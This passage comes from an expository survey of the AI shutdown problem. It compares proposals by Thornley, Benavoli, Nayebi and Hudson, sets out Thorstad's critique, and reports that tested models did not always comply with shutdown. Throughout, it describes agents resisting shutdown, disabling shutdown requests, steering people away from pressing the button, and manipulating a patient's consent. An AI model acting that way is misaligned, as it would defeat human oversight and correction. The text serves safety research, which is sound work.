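An agent that maximised the expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown, since resisting gives 1.8 on average and allowing shutdown gives 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in both columns, so it allows shutdown. This assumes that competent agents won't give anything up to change the odds between prizes if they have no preference among them. If you would be equally happy with any flavour on an ice cream shop's prize wheel, you wouldn't bribe the owner to rig it.

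The guarantee applies only when resisting would lose the agent something. If resisting instead gained the agent a paperclip at each length, it would resist. Incomplete preferences also expose some agents to money pumps, but Thornley replies that an agent can avoid them by making a plan and sticking to it.

The main objection is that an agent with no preference about how long it lasts will often be less useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses agents that Cullen and colleagues trained on this principle to collect coins in a simple game. In one example, the game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects both coins. The agent with no preference about length extends it only about half the time, and that rate would stay the same even if the longer game offered a thousand coins.

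Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to that of a man who refuses to pay his taxes because he thinks he will be better off not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail. The man ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley responds to a similar example, in which a driver declines to pay someone to protect her car. She makes a mistake because she would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than save the money and have a smashed one. Thornley's agent has no such preference between short and long lives, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. This reply defends the agent's rationality but doesn't help its users, who may want it to take precautions that keep it running. Hudson also objects on safety grounds that the agent may treat a very small chance of continuing to run after a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed.

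### Putting the instruction first

Benavoli and colleagues keep complete preferences but give the shutdown instruction priority over everything else. In their model, the human tells the robot either to shut down or to stay on. The robot must never block a shutdown the human has asked for or cause one the human hasn't. They also require *mutual preferential independence*, meaning that the preference between tasks doesn't depend on whether the robot shuts down, and the preference about shutting down doesn't depend on the task.

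Under this condition utility is additive, with one score for shutting down or staying on and another for the task. Separability is enough for a sum here because shutting down is a yes-or-no choice, but it was not enough in the example of flats with three sizes and three locations. Suppose the scores are the same whatever the human says. If shutting down has the higher score, the robot will sometimes shut down when she wants it to stay on, and if staying on has the higher score, it will sometimes stay on when she wants it to shut down. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot can obey both instructions, for every possible task, only if the score for shutting down depends on the instruction. Utility is still a sum for each instruction taken separately, but no single sum works for both because the preference flips.

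They first consider a bonus for doing as the human says. If a task can be worth anything from 0 to 10, a bonus of 11 is enough to make the robot obey. But ten tasks together could be worth 100, so the bonus would have to grow with the amount of work. An infinite bonus would always be large enough, but every obedient outcome would then be infinitely good, and the robot couldn't tell good work from bad. Their solution is *lexical priority*, in which the robot first compares options by whether they follow the instruction and considers the task only to break ties.

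Lexical priority violates the continuity axiom, because no amount of good work can make up for the slightest risk of disobedience. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that gave "do not kill" lexical priority might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee, since any drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown more manageable because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for instance by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. They also warn that a robot may not learn the right priority from examples. If its training data omit what the human said, it will learn to prefer shutting down or staying on according to which people chose more often.

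For the button, the bigger problem is that their model treats the instruction as given. The robot can try to block a shutdown, but it can't influence what the human asks for. Suppose we add lexical priority for obedience to the opening table. Continuing without a press and shutting down after one are equally obedient, so the agent ranks them by the value of their outcomes, 10 and 6. So an agent that always puts obedience first can still prefer that nobody presses the button.

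Nayebi addresses this by giving the agent separate scores for deferring to the human, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Because the value of the task has an upper limit, large but finite weights on the safety scores can make them outweigh it. Nayebi proves that in a one-round version of the off-switch game, the best policy is to wait for the human, leave the switch usable and say nothing false. This gives the agent a reason to protect the button, which compensation did not. But the designers must describe every kind of interference that matters. The score for truthfulness, for example, depends only on whether each statement is true, so it wouldn't penalise an agent for discouraging shutdown by choosing which truths to mention.

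### Goals that accept changes

Hudson doubts that designers can list every way an agent might prevent a shutdown request, since the agent may find ways they missed. Hudson instead starts with almost any goal and changes how the agent scores its actions. Hudson treats shutdown as one kind of update to an agent's goal and intends the method to cover other kinds too.

In Hudson's main example, an agent wants to reach a target but has to cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. If it can refuse requests, it goes straight to the target and ignores them. If the designers ban refusals, it makes a detour to a button that disables the requests. If they reward it for accepting requests, it goes back and forth over the tile to trigger more of them. The last two cases show the incentives from the opening table, first to prevent the press and then to cause it.

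Hudson's method first gives the agent a way to refuse requests without giving anything up, so the agent has no reason to use resources to prevent them. The method then scores each action by how well the original goal would be met if the agent took that action and refused all requests, even if it actually accepts them. A small bonus for accepting makes the agent prefer to accept. The numbers below are invented and use a bonus of 0.1.

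| Action | Original goal | New score |
|---|---|---|
| **Goes straight, refuses requests** | 10 | 10 |
| **Goes straight, accepts requests** | 6 | 10.1 |
| **Makes the detour, refuses requests** | 9 | 9 |
| **Makes the detour, accepts requests** | 9 | 9.1 |

Going straight and accepting requests is the worst option under the original goal, because a shutdown may stop the agent from reaching the target, but it is the best option under the new scores. The agent must also be *myopic*, meaning it cares only about the score for its current action. Otherwise it might resist a change of goal to keep earning these scores later.

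Hudson proves that an agent with the new goal accepts updates without performing worse before one arrives. The proof covers any original goal that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself, and assumes that an action has the same effects whatever the agent's goal is. Hudson also tested the method in a small simulated world with two kinds of tile that could trigger a shutdown, only one of which was authorised. The agent was supposed to disable the unauthorised kind and accept any request from the other. Agents trained by this method usually did so, while agents trained by the other methods Hudson tried almost never did.

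The method resembles compensation, since it scores the agent as if it had lost nothing from the request, and it shares some of compensation's weakness. Hudson acknowledges that it doesn't discourage an action that prevents requests without lowering the agent's score, so the designers have to make sure that interference lowers the score at least slightly. If disabling the requests were on the quickest route to the target, the agent would do it. The scores also depend on accurate predictions of what would happen if the agent refused, so it needs some experience of refusing, at least in training. To stop it from building other agents that resist updates, the designers still need a list of the actions that would create them. Hudson also says that an agent that accepts every request can do a lot of damage before anyone makes one.

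### Does the standard problem describe the danger?

Thorstad questions whether this work shows that advanced AI would be hard to shut down before it caused a catastrophe. Much of his criticism concerns a 2024 theorem by Thornley. Thornley proved that, given assumptions such as transitivity, an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one. A crucial assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens as a result of interfering with the button, not about whether it has interfered.

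In Thorstad's view, the theorem describes what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it than not. Once Thorstad tells him to drop it, the dog would rather drop it, and does. Similarly, a request to shut down may change what an artificial agent prefers.

One reason for an agent to stop when asked is that the request is evidence of danger. Suppose continuing is worth 10 if all goes well and -1,000 if it leads to a catastrophe. If the agent thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand, continuing is worth about 9.9. If an urgent request raises that chance to 5 percent, continuing is worth -40.5, and an agent that cares about catastrophes will want to stop. An agent that respects people's wishes also has a reason not to defy a request, which violates Thornley's assumption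 that the agent doesn't care about interference as such.

These are good reasons to expect some agents to comply, but an agent that prefers to obey when asked may still prefer not to be asked. A dog that reliably drops things on command may learn to eat them out of sight, where no one will give the command. The agent in the opening table behaves in the same way. Thorstad's point about evidence is a better reply to this problem, because an agent that cares about avoiding catastrophe should want to hear a warning, just as the robot in the off-switch game wants to hear the human's decision. That reply depends on what the agent cares about. Thorstad thinks those who predict catastrophe need to argue that the agent would care so little about people that it would ignore an emphatic warning of disaster. An agent may fail to do everything we want, he says, without being that indifferent.

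He also drops the requirement that the agent must not cause a shutdown request. He is concerned only with cases in which the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe, and encouraging a request might be desirable in those cases. This makes the table much easier to fill in, because the agent no longer needs to be exactly indifferent to whether the button is pressed. For those cases, any number from 10 upwards could replace the 6. But most uses of a shutdown button involve lower stakes, and a developer who wants a reliable assistant will still mind if it keeps asking people to switch it off.

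Thorstad also criticises a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that would have performed perfectly in training. In some new situations, most of those goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that agents generalise from what they have learned. Someone who has learned not to steal will probably not steal an unattended albino snake, even if she has never seen one. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) report that the seven current models they tested usually complied with requests to shut down, but none did so every time.

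### Anything that is bad unless something else happens

The same problem can arise with any objective on which X is bad unless Y holds, if the agent can affect Y. The agent compares the best outcome it can get without Y, where it avoids X, with the best it can get with Y, where it brings X about. It has a reason to prevent Y if the first is better, and to cause Y if the second is better.

For example, the machine gets +3 for sounding the siren during a fire, -2 for sounding it at any other time and 0 for a quiet night, so it will start a fire if it can. The woman asleep in the house prefers a quiet night to a fire with a siren by 7. The reward reflects her preferences about sirens but not about fires. If we subtract 10 for every fire, the machine gets 0 for a quiet night, -2 for a false alarm, -10 for a fire without a siren and -7 for a fire with one. Each number is 10 less than hers, so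 the machine now gains as much as she does from preventing a fire.

This repair works because she wants the machine to share her preference about fires. The developers of the agent with the shutdown button want it to have no preference about whether the button is pressed, and many other permissions and instructions are like this. Suppose a medical assistant should not share a patient's records without the patient's consent. If sharing with consent scores higher than keeping the records private without it, the assistant gains by talking the patient into consenting. If it scores lower, the assistant gains by discouraging the patient or never asking. If the scores are equal, any small benefit from sharing would break the tie.

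The designers could penalize the assistant for influencing her answer, but she may want it to explain the risks and benefits, and a good explanation will also influence her. They would have to decide which kinds of influence help her decide for herself and which don't.
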